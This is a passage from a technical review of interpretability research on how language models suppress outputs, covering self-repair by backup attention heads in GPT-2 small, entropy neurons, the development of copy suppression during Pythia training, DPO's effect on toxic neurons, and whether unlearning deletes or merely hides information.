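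But knowing that A causes B and B causes C doesn't establish that A causes C. Mueller gives the example of a hiker who ducks because a boulder is rolling towards them, and survives because they ducked. The boulder didn't cause the hiker to survive, since without it there would have been no danger. Similarly, a component can lower an output by one route and raise it by another, and only its total effect shows which of the two is larger.

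### Direct suppressors that depend on their target

The negative heads of GPT-2 small directly lower the logit of the correct name, but the name movers control whether they do. McDougall and colleagues replaced only the name movers' input to the negative heads with activations from sentences with three unrelated names. The negative heads then attended almost equally to "Mary" and the first "John", with a difference in attention of 0.08 for head 10.7 and 0.0006 for head 11.10.

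Ablating the name movers therefore silences their suppressors too, and the logit difference falls by less than the name movers had contributed. This is a form of self-repair, in which later components make up for an ablated one. To divide the repair among the heads downstream of the name movers, McDougall and colleagues measured each head's direct contribution to the logit difference before the ablation (x) and after it (y):

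share of repair = (y − x) / (sum of y − x over all downstream heads)

The two negative heads account for 39%. This figure covers one task and leaves out the MLPs.

A single ablation can't show whether a head switches on when the name movers fail or was responding to them all along. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, separated these possibilities by changing the name movers' signal in steps. They took pairs of sentences with the two names exchanged, and moved the outputs of heads 9.6 and 9.9 from their values on one sentence towards their values on the other. The dose λ is 1 in the normal run, 0 halfway and −1 after a full swap. A head that switches on would keep a constant contribution up to some dose and then change. Seven of the ten heads tested in layers 10 and 11 followed a straight line instead:

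contribution = own part + γλ

All seven slopes γ were negative, so these heads helped the right name more, or hurt it less, as the name movers' signal weakened. Head 10.7 had the steepest slope, −0.89, and the next steepest was −0.13. The lines also predicted the results at two doses left out of the fit. Those doses lay between the fitted ones, so another smooth curve might have predicted those results equally well.

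Ahmad and colleagues found similar responses in four models, each with 7 to 9 billion parameters, when the models judged whether statements were true. Of the 81 neurons and other directions they tested, 68 responded to the neurons that carried the verdict, and 52 of those 68 opposed the signal. The researchers picked these 81 because they write words related to truth and falsity, so the proportion may not hold for other components.

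Head 11.10's response was not linear at first, because it also responds to head 10.7 and takes over part of the suppression when 10.7 is missing. Head 10.7 therefore both writes negatively to the logits directly and gates 11.10. When Ahmad and colleagues applied the swap to 10.7 as well, 11.10's response became nearly linear (R² rose from 0.41 to 0.97) and its slope almost quadrupled.

### Backup name movers

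When Wang and colleagues knocked out all three name movers at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%. They gave the name "backups" to the eight heads with the most direct influence on the logit difference after the knockout. Four behave much like name movers, two attend equally to both names, one attends more to the first "John", and one seems to track the subjects of clauses. This variety suggests that the eight heads are not dedicated to replacing the name movers.

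In Gong and colleagues' runs, removing the name movers lowered the logit difference from 2.57 to 2.29, while the backups' combined direct contribution rose from 0.57 to 1.68. The backups were therefore already contributing before the ablation. Freezing them at their normal outputs after removing the name movers lowered the logit difference by a further 0.57, which confirms that their response accounts for part of the compensation. That drop is only about half of the 1.11 increase in their contribution, perhaps because other heads adjusted in turn.

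Wang and colleagues suspected that the backups came from dropout, a training method that randomly disables parts of a network. But McGrath and colleagues found self-repair in models trained without dropout, so dropout can't be the only cause.

#### Do the name movers gate the backups?

If the name movers gate a backup, their output must reach it and make it write less. The weights suggest that this happens. McDougall and colleagues combined the name movers' OV circuits with the QK circuits of later heads, for all 141 names that are single tokens in GPT-2 small. Backup heads attended less to a name when a name mover had copied it. Among the ten heads that Ahmad and colleagues tested, the size of γ also correlated at 0.82 with how strongly the name movers' output feeds into the head's query, but they found no such relation for keys or values. We would expect a route through the query if the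 name movers turn the backups' attention away.

The backup heads also seem to respond specifically to the loss of the name movers rather than to any damage. Gong and colleagues removed other sets of three heads whose loss did similar damage to the task and changed the output by a similar amount. Their method then ranked the known backups no better than chance.

However, when McDougall and colleagues removed the direction for "Mary" from the signal that reaches the backups' queries, most backups hardly changed. If the name movers shift the backups' attention elsewhere, they do so mainly through some other direction, which nobody has identified. Heads 10.1 and 10.6 also did not respond measurably in the main dose experiment, although they did when Ahmad and colleagues used a different reference value.

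The name movers can't gate two of the eight backups, heads 9.0 and 9.7, because these run in parallel with name movers 9.6 and 9.9 and before 10.0. They qualified as backups because they mattered after the knockout, which doesn't require their output to have changed. The name movers therefore probably gate some of the later backups partially, while other backups write the same output as before the knockout.

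A stricter test would ablate the name movers but restore their normal output on the path into one backup's query. If the backup then went back to writing less, that would show that the name movers had been suppressing it.

#### How common compensation is

Self-repair occurs outside the name task too. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, ablated individual heads in Pythia-1B on a million tokens of ordinary text. For each head, they examined the 2% of tokens where its direct effect was largest. Later components compensated for the loss of many late-layer heads, though never perfectly.

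*Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a counterexample. After removing a circuit for distinguishing living from non-living things, the researchers searched the remaining edges for a replacement. In four models, the best replacement recovered less than 0.05% of the behaviour. But the removed circuit was large enough to reproduce at least 85% of the behaviour, so it may have included the backups themselves, or edges that any backup would need.

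### Preemption and overdetermination

Mueller argues that two kinds of redundancy make researchers miss causes when they ablate one component at a time. One is overdetermination, as with the two gates on one target in the worked example. The other is preemption, in which one component produces the effect and also stops a second from producing it. Backup name movers are the standard example of preemption in language models.

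Three small systems show how these cases differ from copy suppression. In each, the first component writes 4:

- A copy suppressor writes −¾ of whatever the first component writes, so the output is 1.
- A backup writes ReLU(4 − the first component's write), which is normally 0, so the output is 4.
- A second sufficient cause also writes 4, but the component that reads the sum passes on at most 4.

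| Change in the output | Copy suppressor | Backup | Second sufficient cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ablate the first component | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| Ablate the second component | +3 | 0 | 0 |
| Ablate both | −1 | −4 | −4 |
| Ablate the first, second frozen | −4 | −4 | 0 |

Mueller writes that ordinary ablation detects the primary component and misses only the backup. This is true if the backup compensates incompletely. If the backup is perfect, as in the table, ablating either component alone has no effect. Ablating both shows that they matter, and freezing the second one distinguishes preemption from overdetermination. In GPT-2 small, Gong and colleagues found that ablating the name movers and backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

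The order of ablation also matters. If a researcher removes the copy suppressor first, the output rises by 3, and removing the copier then lowers it by 4. If the researcher removes the copier first, the output falls by 1, and removing the suppressor then changes nothing. Someone who tried only the second order would conclude that the suppressor has no function. When one component is a backup for another, the whole effect appears when the researcher removes the last of them.

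#### Freezing the components that compensate

Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026) apply the freezing test to whole groups of heads in *Slaying the Hydra*. When they patched each group in GPT-2 small by itself, the backups had a larger effect (0.74) than the name movers (0.14). When they also held some downstream heads at their normal values, the effect was 1.16 for the name movers and 0.60 for the backups. Because researchers rarely know which heads will compensate, the method averages over many random choices of heads to freeze.

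Freezing also blocks the effect of a real gate. If a researcher froze the name movers, for example, S-inhibition heads would seem almost irrelevant, so researchers still need the unfrozen result for comparison. The search method in *Slaying the Hydra* looks for sets of heads whose removal most reduces the right answer's lead, so it will tend to exclude negative heads, as other performance-based searches do.

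Freezing also exposes compensation between attention patterns. In the "Aunt Sally" example, Kamath and colleagues needed fewer than half as many heads once they froze the patterns of the others. They left a detailed study of this effect to future work. One could find the heads that take over by releasing the frozen patterns one head at a time, then check for gating by restoring the earlier heads' output only in the query of each head that takes over.

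#### Testing combinations

Wang and colleagues checked whether their circuit had missed any redundancy by removing the same set of heads, K, from both the circuit C and the full model M:

incompleteness = |F(C without K) − F(M without K)|

Here F is the average logit difference. A circuit that lacks a backup head will fail this test when K contains the primary head, because only the full model can compensate. Scores were low when K was a random set or a whole class of heads. But a greedy search that added heads to K one at a time found sets with scores as high as 3.09, or 87% of the normal logit difference. The circuit was therefore incomplete, even though it included eight backup heads.

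A circuit can match the model's normal performance and still have such gaps. A smaller circuit without the backup or negative heads came within 0.1 of the model's logit difference, while the full circuit was off by 0.46. The smaller circuit still failed the completeness test, even when the researchers removed whole classes of heads.

One can test every combination of components if the group is small enough. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) does this for groups of neurons in language models from three families. Alternative sets of neurons were common when the model's confidence in its answer was low and less common when it was high. Zero ablation and resampling, which substitutes activations from other prompts, gave completely conflicting results for the same neurons. A claim that a component has no backup should therefore specify the prompts and the replacement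 value.

Narrow prompts can make components look redundant when they are not. Mueller imagines one neuron that detects geographical terms and another that detects political terms, both feeding a neuron that predicts country names. On questions that contain both kinds of term, either neuron alone may be enough to produce the prediction. Questions that contain only one kind would show that the two neurons do different things.

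Mueller argues that missing some redundant components to save compute could bias the overall picture, because models may encode some kinds of information more redundantly than others.

An ablation can also be larger or smaller than the researcher realizes. In the dose experiment, replacing head 9.6's output with its average matched λ = 0 for the typical pair of sentences, but in 40% of pairs the average fell outside the range between the head's values on the two sentences. Since the compensating heads respond in proportion to the dose, two studies of the same circuit can report different amounts of self-repair if their ablations differ in size.

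### Repair and suppression through normalisation

Rushing and Nanda found self-repair even for heads in Pythia-1B's last layer, where no attention or MLP layer follows and only the final normalisation can compensate. Suppose a head writes 3 units towards the answer, other components write another 3, and the residual stream also contains 4 units in an unrelated, orthogonal direction. The stream's length is √(6² + 4²) = 7.2, so the normalised output towards the answer is 6/7.2 = 0.83. Removing the head shortens the stream to 5, and the output falls to 3/5 = 0.60. If the divisor had stayed at 7.2, the output would have fallen to 0.42. The change in normalisation therefore offsets almost half of the loss, although the other components write the same amounts as before.

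In the name task, normalisation explains only a small part of the repair. When Gong and colleagues held the normalisation divisors fixed, the backups' importance still grew about 80% as much. In the true-or-false task, Ahmad and colleagues found that normalisation explained at most 4.5% of the compensation they checked. That figure may be too low for ordinary ablation, because they swapped the signal for its opposite, which doesn't necessarily reduce the residual stream's norm as deleting the signal does.

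Normalisation provides a third route to suppression, because a component can weaken the output by increasing the divisor. Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, studied entropy neurons, such as neuron 945 in GPT-2 medium. These neurons write large vectors into directions that the unembedding almost ignores. GPT-2 small has about a dozen such directions out of 768. In the example above, once the head is removed, the stream has 3 units towards the answer and 4 elsewhere. If a neuron adds 12 units in an ignored direction, the length rises from 5 to 13 and the output falls from 0.60 to 0.23. Every other logit shrinks by the same factor, so the top answer usually stays the same.

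To confirm the mechanism, Stolfo and colleagues replaced each neuron's activation with its average, first letting the divisor change and then holding it fixed. For 100 randomly chosen neurons in GPT-2 small's last layer, holding the divisor fixed made no significant difference. For the six entropy neurons they examined, it removed much of the effect of replacing the activation, and in some cases nearly all of it. They found similar neurons in other models, including LLaMA2 7B and Gemma 2B.

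An entropy neuron can look like a gate, because its direct attribution is close to zero but ablating it changes the output. A researcher can distinguish the two by running the ablation in two ways. If all the other components are frozen and only the final normalization layer's divisor can change, an entropy neuron in the last layer keeps its effect, while a gate loses most of its effect. If the divisor is fixed and the other components can respond, the results are reversed.

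## How each kind of suppression appears in training

Checkpoints, the copies of a model that researchers save during training, can show how a suppressor developed. If a component that favours some output has no visible effect at one checkpoint, it may not have formed yet. Another component may also be cancelling its write, or something upstream may be keeping it inactive. If the model has been fine-tuned, the fine-tuning may have removed the component.

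### An early preference for the wrong name

Each Pythia model has 154 public checkpoints. In *Copying Before Suppression*, Tejas Dahiya and Cole Blondin tested three of these models on the name task over the course of training and found that they get worse at it before they get better. At step 2,000 of 143,000, the model with 160 million parameters gave "Mary" a higher logit than "John" on only 31.7% of prompts, where guessing would give 50%. The average logit difference was −0.753, compared with +3.79 at the end of training. Nine other training runs of the same model, with different random seeds, data orders or starting weights, all had the same dip. The model kept improving on ordinary text during the dip.

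The dip is a reversal in the relative scores of two unlikely answers. At its lowest point, "John" had an average probability of 2.4% and "Mary" 1.2%, and the model's top prediction was some other word on nearly 99% of prompts.

To find its cause, Dahiya and Blondin selected 21 of the model's 144 heads that seemed to reduce its preference for the right name. On new prompts, replacing these heads' outputs at the last token with their averages over prompts without a repeated name raised the logit difference by 0.80. They then replaced only the values the heads read at the first "John" with those from a prompt that had the other name there. The logit of the original name fell by 2.03 and that of the substituted name rose by 2.26, so the heads were copying whichever name they read.

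Little opposed this copying. At the low point, head 8.9, which helps the right name more than any other head in the trained model, gave the second "John" 0.9% of its attention, and its output had a projection of −0.03 onto the "John" logit. A thousand steps later, the attention was 85% and the projection was −1.34. By the end of training, they were 93% and −6.22.

Low attention alone doesn't show that a head is untrained, since an upstream gate could also be directing its attention elsewhere. Dahiya and Blondin therefore copied the trained head's weights into the same head of the early model and let that model run on its own activations. The logit difference rose from −0.753 to +0.849, which is 35% of the way to its final value. In the models with 410 million and 1 billion parameters, the same transplant moved it 68% and 41% of the way. Transplanting a random set of eight heads moved it 11%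 at most. The early model therefore already supplied much of the input that the trained head needs, but lacked the head's trained weights.

Multiplying the early head's output by 16 raised the logit difference only to −0.535, so the early head was not a weak version of the later one either. In the 410-million-parameter model, also transplanting eight heads that write the right name raised the recovery from 68% to 88%, so part of the remaining gap has nothing to do with suppression.

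The order of events may be fairly general. In two separately trained GPT-2 models, different heads became the suppressor. At step 1,500, both models strongly preferred the wrong name, but replacing the future suppressor's output had almost no effect. At the end of training, the same replacement lowered the logit difference by 1.93 in one model and 1.51 in the other.

### A missing direct write or a missing gate

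*Detection Without Suppression*, an abstract from the ICML 2026 conference, describes the same dip but attributes it to a different missing component, the S-inhibition heads. In the trained model, these heads reduce the name movers' attention to "John", but during the dip they had little measurable effect. A linear probe (a simple classifier trained on the residual stream) could still tell with 99% accuracy whether the second "John" was a repetition, while accuracy on the name task was 41%.

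The abstract almost certainly describes an earlier version of the project in Dahiya and Blondin's longer paper, so the two should not count as independent evidence. The longer paper cites their own ICML 2026 workshop paper on a "training-time sign flip" in this circuit, and the abstract's subtitle is "A Sign Flip in IOI Circuit Formation". The measurements also nearly match. Replacing the residual stream at the second "John" changed the logit difference by +0.94 during the dip and −4.13 after recovery in the abstract, and by +0.95 and −4.12 in the longer paper.

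The probe result is weaker evidence than it seems, because the same kind of probe reached about 89% on a model with random weights. Dahiya and Blondin tested whether the direction that encodes repetition causes the preference for "John". If it did, subtracting it from the early model's residual stream should have raised accuracy, but accuracy fell from 31.7% to 23.0% as they subtracted more of it.

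The longer paper attributes the missing suppression to a direct writer, while the abstract attributes it to a gate. The abstract's evidence for the gate is ablation, which can't distinguish the two. Head 8.9 also attends from the last token to the second "John", as S-inhibition heads do, so the abstract may have counted it as one of them. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) classes head 8.9 in the trained 160-million-parameter model as a copy-suppression head, which lowers the wrong name's logit. The large negative projection supports this. But the paper also lists name movers in layers 9 and 10, and 8.9 could be gating those too. Ablating 8.9 with those name movers frozen would show how much of its effect is direct.

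The trained circuit contains both kinds of suppressor. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (Tigges, Hanna and colleagues, 2024) traces it through the checkpoints of Pythia models with up to 2.8 billion parameters. The S-inhibition heads steer the name movers but not the copy-suppression heads. Name movers appear after 2 to 8 billion tokens of training, so the low point at step 2,000, or about 4.2 billion tokens, falls while the model is learning to copy names.

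The copying heads suggest that the gate was missing too. Of the 21 heads that favour "John" at the low point, Tigges and colleagues identify 4.6 as a name mover for part of training, and *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* identifies 8.2 and 10.7 as name movers in the trained model. (This 10.7 is unrelated to negative head 10.7 in GPT-2 small.) Later in training, the 21 heads as a group favour "Mary". One explanation is that name movers first copy the repeated name, and S-inhibition heads later redirect them to "Mary". If so, the direct suppressor and the gate were both undeveloped during the dip, and the model recovered as both formed.

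Merullo and colleagues tested part of this idea in the same Pythia model. They found an inhibition head, 6.6, and isolated the part of its trained weights that carries the signal. Inhibition grew stronger when they added this part to the head at earlier checkpoints and weaker when they subtracted it. However, they describe its target, head 9.5, as a mover, while *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* lists 9.5 as a head that lowers the right name's logit. If 9.5 does lower the logit of the name it attends to, shifting its attention from "John" to "Mary" would hurt the answer. Computing the copy score used on GPT-2 small's heads would show which description is right.

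A head can stop performing a function during training without being suppressed. Head 4.6 stops acting as a name mover at around 30 billion tokens, and Tigges and colleagues found that other heads take over when one loses its function. Their circuits include only heads whose ablation lowered the logit difference, so they leave out any head that works against the right answer and can't show when such heads appear.

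It is still unclear why copying develops first. Dahiya and Blondin suggest that suppression may become useful only once there is copying to suppress, or that the training data may determine the order. Models from *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* could help decide between these explanations. The paper trained two 1-billion-parameter models with Pythia's architecture and data, masking about 32% of the tokens in one so that it received no training signal from repeated sequences. If suppression depends on copying, that model should have weaker copy-suppression heads or none. Nearly identical tokens can still teach a model to copy, so a stricter version masks 52.5%.

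### Preference training and toxicity

Fine-tuning starts from a model that already has the unwanted behaviour, so a low output afterwards can't mean that the circuit never formed. Lee and colleagues found that DPO on GPT-2 medium left the toxic neurons almost unchanged (each parameter had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its original value) but shifted the residual stream so that these neurons fired less.

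This shift came largely from inactive neurons. GPT-2's activation function gives an inactive neuron a small negative activation instead of zero. If that activation is −0.1 and training changes the neuron's value vector by d, its contribution to the stream changes by −0.1d. Most value vectors in the preceding layers therefore moved in the opposite direction to the shift they produced. Each contribution was tiny, but together they were enough to reduce the toxic neurons' activations. A researcher who ablated one component at a time would probably find no suppressor.

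The toxicity score is not enough to identify the mechanism either. Lee and colleagues also made a direct negative write by subtracting a toxicity direction from the original model's last layer. This lowered the score to 0.245, close to the 0.208 after DPO, and affected the model's predictions of ordinary text about as much as DPO did.

Yang and colleagues dispute how much the toxic neurons explain. They sorted all neurons whose output moved away from toxicity during DPO into groups, based on the direction of each neuron's value vector and the sign of its activation. A neuron writes toxicity if its value vector points towards toxicity and its activation is positive, or if its value vector points away from toxicity and its activation is negative. The other neurons write against toxicity.

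They then set groups of neurons in the original models to the average activations those neurons had after DPO. The table shows the share of DPO's toxicity reduction that each change reproduced, calculated from their scores.

| Neurons changed | GPT-2 medium | Llama-3.1 8B | Gemma-2 2B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The 256 most aligned with toxicity | 24% | 3% | 2% | 16% |
| All that wrote toxicity and now write less | 98% | 12% | 62% | 63% |
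| Those, plus all that now write more against it | 121% | 85% | 94% | 117% |

Some totals exceed 100% because the groups leave out the neurons that DPO moved towards toxicity, a little under half of all neurons.

In GPT-2 medium, turning down the neurons that write toxicity is enough to explain the drop in toxicity, as Lee and colleagues proposed, but only if we include tens of thousands of neurons that write it weakly along with the few that write it strongly. In Llama-3.1 8B, the same change reproduces just 12% of the drop, and most of the effect appears only when the neurons that write against toxicity also become stronger. Gating therefore seems to dominate in GPT-2 medium, and direct negative writes in Llama-3.1 8B. The exact split is uncertain because Yang and colleagues added the groups of neurons in a fixed order, and a group's share can depend on which groups were added before it.

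The grouping also depends on using a single direction for toxicity. When Yang and colleagues used three directions in GPT-2 medium, most neurons pointed towards toxicity along some and away from it along others. So the same neuron can be a target for one kind of toxic language and a suppressor for another.

### Unlearning

Machine unlearning tries to remove the effect of particular training data without training a new model from scratch. *Position* (2026) argues that much of what researchers call unlearning in language models only makes certain outputs less likely. The proper comparison is a model trained without the data, which might still give the unwanted answer some probability if it could infer that answer from the remaining data. A very low probability is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for removal.

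*Suppression or Deletion* (2026) uses sparse autoencoders to examine models' internal activations and finds that most approximate unlearning methods leave the information recoverable in intermediate layers, even when output tests indicate success. It uses "suppression" for anything short of deletion, so the result doesn't show whether the models suppress the information through direct negative writes or upstream gating.

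A much smaller network shows how gating can turn into removal. Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Hidden, Not Deleted*, trained autoencoders to compress 16 features into four dimensions and reconstruct them. Two of the features, A and B, pointed in opposite directions along the same line. The researchers then trained the network to stop reporting B while it continued to report the others. Each output is

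output = ReLU(u·h + b)

where h is the compressed representation, u is the output's weight vector and b is a constant called the bias.

In the first experiment, the encoder, which produces h, was frozen. Training pushed the B output below its threshold, although B still raised the input to the ReLU. The bias acted as a gating suppressor. After suppression, the output separated inputs with B from inputs without it with an AUROC of 0.505, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Restoring the old bias raised the AUROC to 0.815. Recovery was incomplete, since the output detected only 35.5% of inputs with B at a false-positive rate of about 1%.

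Another intervention, replacing the ReLU with an absolute value, raised the B output, but raised it more when B was missing, and the score fell to 0.159. Because a larger output alone can mislead, a claim to have found a hidden feature needs a test on inputs that lack the feature.

When the encoder could change as fast as the rest of the network, the length of B's vector shrank from 0.2 to 0.0023. Restoring the bias then left the score at 0.501, because almost no signal remained. Training on only the other 15 outputs could also weaken B, since B interferes with them in the shared space. Probes more flexible than a linear one still detected some information about B, so a failed recovery or a failed linear probe does not prove that the information was removed.

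Smooth activation functions make complete gating harder. With GELU in place of the ReLU, suppression shrank the B output by a factor of about 19 but preserved the distinction, with the score falling only from 0.853 to 0.851.

### Tests for removal, opposition and gating

Suppose the trigger originally supplies 4 to a target with a ReLU, and the target writes 4 to the output. After fine-tuning, the output is 0. The target's weights may have changed so that it no longer responds to the trigger, the trigger may be gone, or a suppressor may be writing −4 to the output or subtracting 6 from the target's input. A researcher who has the model from before and after fine-tuning can tell these four cases apart without restoring the behaviour.

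The researcher records the tuned model's residual stream and calculates what the original target would have done with it:

| Measurement on the tuned model's stream | Target removed | Trigger removed | Direct negative write | Upstream gating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation of the tuned target | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Activation of the original target | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Positive input to the original target | 4 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
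| Negative input to the original target | 0 | 0 | 0 | 6 |

The researcher can confirm the answer causally by trying to reproduce the suppression in the original model, as Yang and colleagues did. Copying in the suppressor's write only along its path to the output should lower the score if the suppression is direct, while copying it in only along its path to the target should lower it if the suppressor is a gate. If neither lowers the score, the suppression may be spread over many components, and the researcher has to copy in their changes together.

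These comparisons assume that a direction in the residual stream means the same thing in both models. That is reasonable after light fine-tuning, such as the DPO training of GPT-2 medium, but less so between distant pretraining checkpoints. The transplants in Pythia worked anyway. If they had failed, the cause could have been either a missing input or a mismatch between the checkpoints.

A target with no positive input might never have worked, so to claim removal, a researcher also needs an earlier checkpoint in which the target was active. Even then, the measurements show only that one route is gone. To claim that the information itself is gone, the researcher would have to look for other routes and compare the model with one that was not trained on the data.

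Training left the weights of the toxic neurons in GPT-2 medium intact, which rules out removal of the target. The evidence from Lee and colleagues doesn't fully establish whether training gated the neurons or weakened their trigger, because both would lower the neurons' input. However, the residual stream moved in a similar direction across prompts, which looks more like added suppression than the loss of a trigger that varies with the text. Comparing the positive and negative parts of the neurons' input before and after training would test this directly.
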